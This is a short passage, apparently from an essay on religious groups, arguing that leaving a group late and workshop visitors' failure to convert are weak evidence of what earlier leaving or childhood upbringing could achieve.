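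Leaving later is also weak evidence that a person could have left earlier. A woman who leaves after eighteen months has shown that she could leave then, when she may have been tired, disappointed or newly in touch with her family, but she may not have been able to leave in her first week.

The visitors to these workshops were also mostly young adults who already had opinions, and had friends and homes to go back to. Ruth's parents had eighteen years, starting when she was an infant, so the Church's failure to convert most of its visitors is weak evidence of what her parents could have achieved.
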